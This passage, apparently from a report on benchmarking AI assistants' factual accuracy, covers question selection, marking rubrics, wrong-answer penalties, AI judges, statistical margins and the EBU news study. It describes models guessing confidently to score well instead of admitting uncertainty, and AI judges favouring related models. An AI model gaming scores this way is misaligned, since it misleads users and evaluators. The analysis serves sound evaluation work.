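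Assistants also applied one country's rules to another. Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning Britain, as a British user might. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years, so someone who relied on the answer could fail to declare one. Laughlin also found that the assistants often missed differences between the parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions.

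The same mistake can happen within one country. Customers with slow broadband can leave a contract without a penalty only if their provider has signed a voluntary code, but answers from AI Overviews and Meta AI extended this right to all contracts. A customer who relied on those answers might cancel and be charged a penalty.

In 2025, Which? tested whether AI tools would notice a false premise by asking how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings or investment account, and the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and the last two also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. Meta AI did better than ChatGPT on this question, although it had the lowest overall score in the test.

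These tests do not measure how often people come to harm, because the testers did not follow anyone who acted on an answer. An answer can also be harmful without containing a false statement. When asked about a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies notorious for high fees alongside the government's free service. A tester who checked only whether each sentence was true could have passed both answers.

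## How are questions chosen and answers marked?

Testers choose the questions, establish the right answers and write the marking instructions before any model takes the test. Once the answers are marked, they decide how to combine the marks. Each of these choices can move a model up or down the ranking without any change in the model itself.

### Choosing the questions

Questions from real users give the best estimate of how often people get wrong answers. But leading models answer many of them correctly, so a tester who wants to tell those models apart needs harder ones.

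Google's FACTS, a set of four accuracy tests, shows how much this filtering can affect scores. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe building the recall test from questions that interest many users, choosing those on the least common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web for provisional answers, and the team kept only questions whose answers had support on Wikipedia. Five freely downloadable models then tried the questions without search, and the team kept those that all five got wrong. One of the remaining questions is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. A model that gets 76% of such questions right would presumably do much better on ordinary ones.

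Filtering can also favour or handicap a developer. For the part of FACTS that tests web search, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which probably made that part slightly harder for Google's own models. For the recall part, they kept only questions for which Gemini had found an answer with support on Wikipedia, which may have helped Google's models.

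Testers can also draw questions from professional documents. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, did this for a benchmark covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that software wrote the questions from authoritative publications and then revised them. It changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a 2020 decision of the Privy Council, because several cases would have fitted the original. It dropped a question about when a programming language's documentation was last modified, because that would have tested knowledge of a web page more than of the subject. This method makes it easy to add topics, but Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and most people ask chatbots easier ones.

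It may be better to base tests for a particular profession on the work its members do. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) describes a workshop at which 23 journalists identified six uses to test, including summarising, background research and fact-checking. They found that newsrooms' needs vary widely and that sharing real material raises confidentiality problems. Broad tests are still a poor substitute. GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier models at establishing who took a photo, when and where, but the investigative group Bellingcat found it significantly worse than an older model at working out locations.

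Questions about known false claims, such as those NewsGuard asks, make up an unknown and probably small share of what people ask. A tester could combine them with ordinary questions and publish a separate score for each group.

### Establishing and dating the right answer

People need to check reference answers, even those drafted by software. For the recall part of FACTS, three people independently checked each question and answer. They had to look beyond the page that came with the answer and reject the answer if reliable sources contradicted it, if they could find no support for it, or if the topic was disputed. They could propose a correction, which another person had to approve. For the search part, three people checked whether the answer was right, whether a different answer could also be right, and whether the answer was likely to change within five years. Cheng and colleagues kept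 a question only if all three were satisfied on every point.

The tester also has to decide how precise an answer must be. FACTS accepts any boiling point from 203 to 206°C for the chemical triphosgene. Artificial Analysis asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and counts "25" as partly correct when the reference answer is 24.8.

Facts that change need a date as well. The BBC and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide based on the European broadcasters' study, gives two examples. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although the source it cited correctly reported that he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. A marker who only compared this answer with its source would have passed it, because it accurately repeated an article from 2023, but Sweden joined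 in 2024 and NATO had 32 members by the time of the test.

A good reference answer for Eastmere's parking permit would be "£75 a year from 1 April 2026; £60 before that". The marker could then tell an outdated answer from an invented one. Somebody would also have to recheck the council's page on the day of the test.

FACTS mostly avoids this work by asking about facts that are unlikely to change or specifying a date in the question. This keeps the reference answers valid for years, but it leaves out prices, tax rates and deadlines, which assistants often get wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that FACTS doesn't cover fast-changing information. A public rating would need to include questions about it, despite the extra work.

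### Writing the marking instructions

For short answers, a rubric can be simple. Artificial Analysis marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Longer answers need a rubric that identifies the facts that matter. For FACTS questions about pictures, people listed the essential facts and some less important ones. To pass, an answer had to satisfy an AI judge that it covered the essential facts and that it didn't contradict any fact on the list, common knowledge or the picture. One model's otherwise correct description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it put the artist's signature in the wrong place and the wrong colour. Few users would care about that error as much as an error in one of the essential facts.

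Which model scores higher also depends on which of the two checks is used. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 68% of its answers, compared with 60% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 65% of its answers, compared with 59% for Gemini.

A rubric must also deal with answers that avoid mistakes by saying almost nothing. Suppose a user supplies a company's financial report and asks why revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges" is faithful to the report but doesn't explain the fall. In the part of FACTS that tests faithfulness to documents, AI judges check whether each answer addresses the request, and an evasive answer counts as inaccurate.

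Recording the kind of error makes the results more useful to developers and users. The toolkit distinguishes eight kinds of factual error, including invented facts, misreported sources and claims that are too broad. For example, ChatGPT gave seven as the number of bird flu cases "in the UK and Europe", when that was the number for the UK alone. "Too broad" is a better description than "false", because it shows that the figure was real but applied to too large an area.

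### Marking whole answers or single claims

Suppose an assistant tells an Eastmere resident that a permit costs £75 a year, it lasts 12 months, residents can apply online, they need proof of address, and a second permit costs the same. The first four claims are true, but a second permit costs £120. The answer fails if the tester marks it as a whole, but scores four out of five, or 80%, if the tester marks each claim separately.

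If the assistant adds five more true claims, such as the council's opening hours, its claim score rises to 90%, although the resident is no better informed about the second permit. Marking each claim separately therefore rewards padding. If the tester marks whole answers instead, an assistant can pass by saying less, for example by giving only the £75 price. Requiring each answer to include the essential facts reduces both problems. The tester could also publish the share of answers with at least one serious error alongside the share of false claims.

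Splitting answers into claims became common in research partly because software can do it, but finding the false claims is difficult. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a leading automatic checker, using GPT-4 and Google search, had an F1 score of only 0.63 for finding false claims. F1 combines precision and recall with the same formula as the Open Data Institute's claim score. If the checker's precision and recall were equal, it would miss 37% of the false claims, and 37% of the claims it flagged would be true. Newer checkers are probably better, but a tester still has to measure how much they miss.

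### Combining the marks in FACTS

Google DeepMind (2025) launched the four-part version of FACTS in December 2025. The overall score is the plain average of the four parts. These were the three best results at launch:

| Part | What the model has to do | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Answer short questions without searching | 76.4% | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| Search | Answer harder questions with a search tool | 83.8% | 63.9% | 77.7% |
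| Grounding | Write a long answer based only on a supplied document | 69.0% | 74.2% | 69.6% |
| Multimodal | Answer questions about pictures | 46.1% | 46.9% | 44.1% |
| Overall | Average of the four parts | 68.8% | 62.1% | 61.8% |

A plain average assumes that all four abilities matter equally. Somebody who never uploads pictures could leave out the multimodal part, which would put GPT-5 (67.7%) ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (67.1%) instead of behind it. The overall score also doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with documents than its successor. A law firm that wants to summarise contracts would do better to look at the documents part alone.

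By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the search part of FACTS with 85.56% and the parametric part with 78.93%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Developers have released newer models since. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, runs the tests and holds the private questions, so FACTS is a first-party test of Gemini. It is still a useful example for outside testers because Google has published its methods in detail.

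### How many points is "I don't know" worth?

The headline FACTS score gives an abstention zero, the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that this kind of scoring rewards guessing. A model that doesn't know somebody's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses, and no chance if it says "I don't know". If developers train and select models to do well on such tests, the models will tend to guess. The researchers found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues have since set out the argument in the journal *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

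One solution is to deduct points for wrong answers:

score = right − k × wrong

Here k is the penalty for a wrong answer, and an abstention scores zero. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected gain from answering is p − k(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

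Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model B gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 35.

| Penalty k | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 29% | 58 | 58 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 55 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 15 |

A scores higher on plain accuracy, but B scores higher once k, the penalty for each wrong answer, exceeds 0.4. A attempted 35 more questions than B and got 10 more right and 25 more wrong. Those extra attempts succeeded 29% of the time, the break-even rate for a penalty of 0.4.

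Real models can differ even more than this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older model has the higher accuracy, but a penalty of 0.05 for each wrong answer would put the newer one ahead. OpenAI had an interest in presenting its newer model favourably, though that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

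A model that answers more questions can score higher even when wrong answers are penalised. In the search part of FACTS, Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 88.9% of the questions it attempted, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro's 87.6%. But Claude abstained on 27% of all questions and Gemini on 4%. Most of Gemini's additional answers were correct, so it would stay ahead until the penalty for a wrong answer reached about five times the credit for a right one.

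The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong dose of medicine can do far more harm than no answer, while a wrong answer in a pub quiz is no worse than a blank. The OpenAI researchers therefore suggest telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, the penalty is t ÷ (1 − t), so a 90% threshold means losing nine points for a mistake. For 75% the penalty should be 3, although their paper prints 2, an error that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects. The researchers argue that with an explicit rule, one model could be the best at every threshold, whereas a hidden penalty forces developers to guess how cautious a model should be.

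But ordinary users don't attach scoring rules to their questions, and a model that is cautious under exam instructions may be less so without them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) also points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. For a public rating, it would be better to ask the questions without a scoring rule and publish the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions. Readers could then penalize wrong answers as heavily as suits their own use.

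Changing the scoring alone might not stop the guessing. Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

### An index that penalises wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Models answer without search and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

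When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had higher accuracy, at 39% against Claude's 36%, but they gave many more wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. A tester could prevent such a model from ranking so high by also requiring a minimum share of right answers.

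Models have improved greatly since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 67 points and 79% of its answers right. That implies about 12% were wrong, and the remaining 9% were partly right or abstentions. The newer version omits questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 understates the progress.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misunderstand. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all answers that were not fully right, including abstentions. It therefore shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, but not how often that happens. Claude Fable 5.2's rate works out at more than 50%, although only about one in eight of its answers was wrong. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8%, presumably because it declined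 most of the questions.

Artificial Analysis counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of AI ability. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations 5%. These weights are a matter of judgement, but they are public, so readers can dispute them.

### Human markers and AI judges

People can mark a few hundred answers carefully, but Forum AI's NewsBench had more than 12,000, and a daily test would produce even more. Most large tests therefore use AI judges. These usually do well when they only have to compare a short answer with a reference answer, but judging a long answer is much harder.

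Cheng and colleagues tested several candidate judges on 320 answers that people had marked for faithfulness to a document. Their published rates imply that people passed 252 and failed 68. The table compares three of the judges with a hypothetical judge that passes every answer.

| Judge | Bad answers caught, out of 68 | Good answers wrongly failed, out of 252 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
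| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 3 | 81% |
| A judge that passes everything | 0 | 0 | 79% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people most often, but it missed 58 of the 68 bad answers. Agreement is misleading here because most answers were good. Cheng and colleagues instead used a measure that gives good and bad answers equal weight, and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. Even these two missed many errors, so a single verdict from either is weak evidence that an answer is faithful.

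The same caution applies to Forum AI's figure of 86% agreement with its experts. If about 70% of the answers contained no factual error, as NewsBench found, a judge that passed every answer for accuracy would have agreed with the experts about 70% of the time. Forum AI also adjusted its judges repeatedly until they reached 86%. If it measured agreement on the same answers it used for these adjustments, the figure would probably be lower on new ones. Marking errors alone are unlikely to explain the large gap between ChatGPT and Grok, but they could explain a gap of a few points.

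Human markers disagree with one another too, and some of their agreement is luck. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people each pass 80% of answers at random, they will agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree 86% of the time, kappa is 0.18 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.56, well below the maximum of 1. A tester should publish kappa for its human markers before comparing an AI judge with them. If experts often disagree about an answer, the rubric may be unclear, or the question may not have a single right answer.

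AI judges can also give higher marks to answers from their own model or related models. FACTS therefore uses judges from two developers to check answers about documents, and Artificial Analysis uses panels of three for some of its other tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge in the parametric part of FACTS, which raises a concern about bias because Gemini models lead that test. Cheng and colleagues repeated the marking with a panel that also included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking stayed the same.

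Style can also influence a judge. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on selected conversations. GPT-4 then gave the model's conversation higher marks, but the model's score on a knowledge test barely changed. Wang and colleagues note that human markers also tend to reward answers they like over accurate ones. Reference answers and strict rubrics help both human and AI markers, and hiding the model's name prevents people from favouring a brand.

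A tester can audit an AI judge by having people mark, without seeing the judge's verdicts, a random sample of answers from every tested model. The sample should include answers that the judge passed, because errors it missed will be among them. The tester can also insert a false date into a good answer and check whether the judge detects it.

An audit can even correct the overall score. If the judge passes a share R of all answers, including a share a of the good ones and b of the bad ones, then:

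true share of good answers = (R − b) ÷ (a − b)

In the FACTS trial, GPT-5, acting as judge, passed 64.1% of the answers, including 72.6% of the good ones and 32.4% of the bad ones. Correcting for its mistakes gives an estimate that 79% of the answers were good, which matches the human markers' result. The correction works on new answers only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates as in the audit. If a judge marks related models more leniently, the tester has to measure the pass rates for good and bad answers separately for each model tested.

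### Questions without an agreed answer

FACTS drops a question if the people checking it find that the topic is disputed. This makes marking more reliable, but the test can't show whether a model presents one side of a dispute as fact. To check for that, a tester needs reference answers that describe the disagreement.

Some questions have no simple yes-or-no answer. When a Czech broadcaster asked whether surrogacy was legal in the country, Perplexity replied that it was banned, but the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. A good reference answer would explain this, and "legal" and "banned" would both fail under the rubric. Where experts disagree about evidence, the rubric could require an answer to give the main positions, the reasons for them, and who holds each one.

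A marker can often find a mistake in an answer to a heated question without settling the argument. For example, a Georgian broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found no information about this on a Georgian news site and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. That reasoning is wrong whatever one thinks of the gesture, because not mentioning an event is different from denying it.

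Markers' politics may affect their judgments. Forum AI tried to prevent this by recruiting former officials, economists and journalists from both American parties. Its paired prompts on voter ID laws also make the marker's opinion less important, because a model that agrees with two opposite claims has contradicted itself. But experts from two parties don't represent every view, and they may all make the same mistake.

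A tester could go further by publishing the marks from each political group separately. If conservative and liberal markers ranked the models in the same order, the ranking would be hard to blame on the markers' politics. Where they disagreed, readers would know which results to distrust. The choice of questions can also introduce bias, since even fair markers would produce a slanted result if most of the false claims in the test were popular with one side.

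## How many questions does a fair ranking need?

A test contains only some of the questions the tester could have asked, and another equally good set would give a slightly different score. Showing which of two similarly accurate models is better usually takes several hundred questions, and often more than a thousand. Many public tests so far have used a few dozen or fewer.

### The margin around a score

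Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the whole pool is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model that gets 70% of 40 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 84%. If the tester kept drawing new sets of questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true accuracy. Which? used 40 questions in 2025, but its experts could give part marks, which usually vary less than right-or-wrong marks and so give a smaller margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. With 675 independent questions, the margin for a model that scores 70% is about 3.5 points.

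The formula fails for perfect scores. If a model gets all 40 questions right, the formula gives a margin of zero, as though the model could never be wrong. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 91% to 100% for the same score.

Neither formula allows for unrepresentative questions, wrong reference answers or biased marking. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that disagreement between AI judges adds an error that more questions can't reduce. If one judge passes 3% more answers than another, a test of 10,000 questions will measure that difference precisely but won't remove it. Published margins, which testers calculate from standard errors, may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical reported standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. A published margin of 4 points should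 then be between 7 and 10.

### Repeated and related questions

Suppose that about 22 broadcasters each put the same 30 questions to an assistant, roughly as in the European news study. They collect about 675 answers, but if the assistant misunderstands one of the questions, it will probably get that question wrong for most of them. The answers therefore contain less information than 675 separate questions would. If each question has m answers, and r is the correlation between answers to the same question, the answers are worth:

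number of answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

A correlation of 0 means that knowing whether one answer is right doesn't help the tester predict whether the others are, and 1 means that the answers are all right or all wrong together.

| Answers | Where they come from | Worth | Margin at 70% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 questions, asked once | 40 | ±14 points |
| 675 | 675 questions, asked once | 675 | ±3.5 points |
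| 675 | 30 questions, correlation 0.1 | 214 | ±6 points |
| 675 | 30 questions, correlation 0.33 | 83 | ±10 points |
| Unlimited | 30 questions, correlation 0.1 | 300 | ±5 points |

Asking 675 different questions gives more precision than repeating 30 questions, no matter how many times they are repeated. Full Fact's daily repeats were a good way to find inconsistent answers, but its 22 questions would be a poor basis for a ranking, however often it asked them.

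Different questions can also be related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the margin of error tripled.

### Comparing two models

Telling a model with 70% accuracy from one with 75% takes about 1,250 questions per model if each model gets its own random set. This assumes the common standards of detecting a real five-point gap 80% of the time (the test's "power") and reporting a gap only 5% of the time when there is none.

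With separate sets, one model may draw easier questions. Asking both models the same questions removes that source of luck. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help to separate them, so the calculation depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on a share d of the questions, and the gap in accuracy is g, the number of questions needed is about:

7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

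If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, exactly one would be right on 40% of the questions, and the tester would still need about 1,250 questions. But models tend to get the same questions wrong. If exactly one is right on only 20%, about 620 questions are enough. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models on real tests and found that this method reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

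Even very large tests can't always reliably rank models with similar scores. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, has 12,032 questions. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between adjacent models in the test's top ten and found that four were too small for the test to detect reliably. Allowing for related questions within each subject raised the number to six. The models in these pairs may still differ, but their order is weak evidence of which is better.

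### Different answers on different tries

A model can also answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the variation caused by which questions the tester happened to choose. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models that each get about half the questions right have to differ by about 11 percentage points before the gap is statistically significant under the simplest method. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging over many tries reduces it to between 2 and 4.

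Wang found that when testers compare models question by question, variation between tries usually matters more than the choice of questions. But in *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test with 37 questions, the choice of questions added nearly twice as much uncertainty as differences between runs. The two results are compatible because a hard question lowers both models' scores, so its effect largely cancels out in a comparison, but not when the tester reports one model's score.

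Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on a calculation that detecting a three-point gap takes 969. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the models. Its own assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the answer to about 730. But that figure still assumes the tester knows each model's exact chance of getting each question right. Under Miller's assumptions about how much answers vary, a tester who asks each question once would need about 3,600 questions, and one who asks ten times would need about 1,000. The recommendation is therefore reasonable for a tester who asks each question about ten times, but too low for one who asks only once.

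Averaging over repeated tries makes a score more precise, but it hides how reliable the model is. Suppose two models both average 99%. Model A has a 1% chance of error on every question, and model B always fails the same 1% of questions. If a tester asks each question 100 times, A has about a 37% chance of getting a given question right every time, while B gets 99% of the questions right every time. Asking again will often expose A's mistakes, but B will repeat its own. Someone who asks 100 different questions once each has about a 37% chance of getting no errors with either model.

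### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, measures this kind of reliability on easy tasks. It has 544 prompts in 136 "families" of four closely related tasks. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Others involve simple arithmetic, sorting, following instructions or spotting a false premise. People without calculators or web search got 91% of the original prompts right, typically in about a minute.

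Each model answered every prompt six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four of the six, picked at random, would all be right. That chance is 100% if all six answers are right, 33% if five are, 7% if four are, and zero otherwise. They then multiplied the results for the four prompts in a family. If a model gets three of the prompts right every time and makes a single mistake on the fourth, it scores 33% for that family, although 23 of its 24 answers are right.

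These are the results for seven of the 18 models:

| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries | Right on four tries at all four prompts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% (±5.2) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% (±5.8) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% (±6.4) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 93.7% | 79.1% (±6.4) |
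| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% (±7.3) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% (±6.0) |

The 92.4% that Rojas reported is the figure for families, so GPT-6.2 Astra fell short on about one family in thirteen. It fell short on about one in forty single prompts. The margins are wide because each model's 3,264 answers come from only 136 families.

GPT-6.2 Astra behaves more like model B than model A. A model with 97.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Astra does so much more often because its errors are concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right.

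The exam is a poor guide to how often people get wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. Very few of the prompts test factual knowledge. Refusals also counted as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by more than four points. But accuracy testers could borrow the method by asking an assistant what an Eastmere permit costs, how much two years of parking would come to, and whether £60 is enough to renew, and repeating each question several times.

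### From scores to stars

Suppose a rating gave five stars to every model that scored at least 80% on families in this exam. Gemini 4 Carbon, with 80.5%, would get five stars, and GPT-6.1 Sol, with 79.1%, would get four. The gap between them is far smaller than either model's margin, and GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly more accurate on single tries. If Carbon's true score were exactly 80.5%, it would score below 80% on more than 40% of new exams of the same size. GPT-6.2 Astra would also get five stars, although it scored 12 points higher than Carbon.

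A stricter rule could require the bottom of a model's interval to reach 80%, which would make a lucky result less likely to earn the fifth star. Carbon would then lose that star, and both GPT-6.2 models would keep it. But the bottom of Gemini 4 Neon's interval is almost exactly 80%, so the rule would only replace one borderline case with another. It's better to publish the score beside the stars.

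The weight given to each category can also decide which model ranks first. More than a third of the families in Google's exam belong to its vision category. Without them, Gemini 4 Neon would score 91.0% and GPT-6.2 Sol 90.1%, reversing their order.

In FACTS, Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by only 0.3 points overall. GPT-5 would have led if web search had counted for 27% of the score instead of 25%, with the other parts sharing the rest equally. Cheng and colleagues published margins of error for each part but not for the overall score. Combining them gives a margin of about 1.2 points for each model, four times the gap between the two. Neither set of weights is wrong, so a rater can't honestly name a winner when such a small change reverses the order.

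### How a rating should show uncertainty

One model can be better than another even when the intervals around their scores overlap. *TraceDance* (2026) compared nine models on 107 sets of tasks for AI agents. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33.5%, with an interval from 28.7% to 38.2%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 29.3%, with an interval from 24.8% to 34.0%. These intervals overlap considerably, but both models attempted the same tasks, and the interval for the gap between them ran from 1.7 to 6.6 points, so Claude's lead was probably real. Testers should publish intervals for the differences between models as well as for their scores.

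TraceDance also gives each model a range of plausible ranks. Claude is first, the ranges for the next four models all fall between second and fifth, and those for the remaining four fall between sixth and ninth. A consumer rating could show these as three groups and list the models within each group alphabetically. This would be less exciting than a numbered list, but it would keep readers from mistaking chance differences in rank for differences in quality.

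With enough answers, even trivial gaps become statistically clear. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each prompt. Treating all 570,000 answers per model as separate evidence gave a clear ranking. But when they estimated how well the ranking would hold for new subjects, several positions became uncertain, and three models could plausibly have been fourth. They suggest setting a minimum gap that matters in practice, such as two points, and treating models closer than that as equivalent. The tester should choose the minimum before seeing the results, so that it can't pick one that favours a particular model.

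*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US standards agency NIST released for comment, also recommends publishing confidence intervals or standard errors and not drawing conclusions beyond what the test was meant to measure, according to Executive Gov. For the public, a plain statement would be enough: "This assistant gets about 66 to 74 out of 100 questions like these right. We found no clear difference between it and the next two."

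### When a rating should expire

A rating should expire when the developer replaces the model, because the new version can perform very differently. On families in Google's exam, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Requests for the old model may even go to the new one. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash before the exam's final tests and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a rating of the older model would no longer have described what users received.

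A model's settings also affect its score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% when it reasoned at length before answering and 35.3% at its low setting. If a developer lowers the default setting to save money, the model's name stays the same but its rating no longer applies. A rating should therefore state the setting as well as the version, and testers should also retest a model when its search tool or standing instructions change.

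Developers may not announce such changes, so the tester has to watch for them. It could ask each assistant the same 200 private questions every week. If about 10% of the marks normally change from week to week, this check would detect a fall of roughly six points 80% of the time. With a 5% false alarm rate, it would also give two or three false alarms a year for each assistant. The tester should therefore run a full retest after an alarm before changing the rating.

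The tester also needs to know how much the marks vary when the model hasn't been updated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* measures this by comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. But that comparison can't fully separate changes in the assistant from changes on the web. NewsGuard warns that repeating its audits weeks later will probably give different results, partly because assistants can by then find articles debunking the false claims. Location, subscription level and earlier conversations can also affect the answers. A weekly check should keep these the same and include some questions whose answers and sources rarely change.

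Every rating also needs an expiry date, since prices and rules change even if the assistant doesn't. A few months seems a reasonable limit for general questions, though a rating on voting rules should expire before the next election. Once a rating expires, the label should show "awaiting retest" instead of the old stars, which would have understated Claude Fable 5.2's score by 24 points.

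## Can one test be fair across languages and countries?

A tester can compare assistants fairly within one language by asking them the same questions and using the same graders. Comparing languages is much harder, because the questions, local facts, available sources and graders may all differ. One of the largest international tests of assistants found serious problems in every language it covered, but it can't show which languages get the worst answers.

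### The European broadcasters' study

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives the full results of the test that the BBC and 21 other public broadcasters ran in 18 countries and 14 languages. The project team chose 30 shared questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Four broadcasters asked them in English and the rest translated them. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, starting a new chat each time.

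271 journalists marked the answers without being told which assistant wrote them. They judged accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether the assistant presented opinion as fact or added opinions of its own. An inaccuracy counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. The share rises to 81% with minor issues included.

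| Answers with a significant issue | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| In sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| In facts, leaving out quotations | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| In context | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest answers with significant factual errors, although its lead over Perplexity on facts could be chance. When inaccurate quotations are also counted, the error rate is 20% overall and between 18% and 22% for each assistant. Without Gemini, the headline figure of 45% would have been about 34%. The 20% is therefore a better measure of how often assistants get the news wrong.

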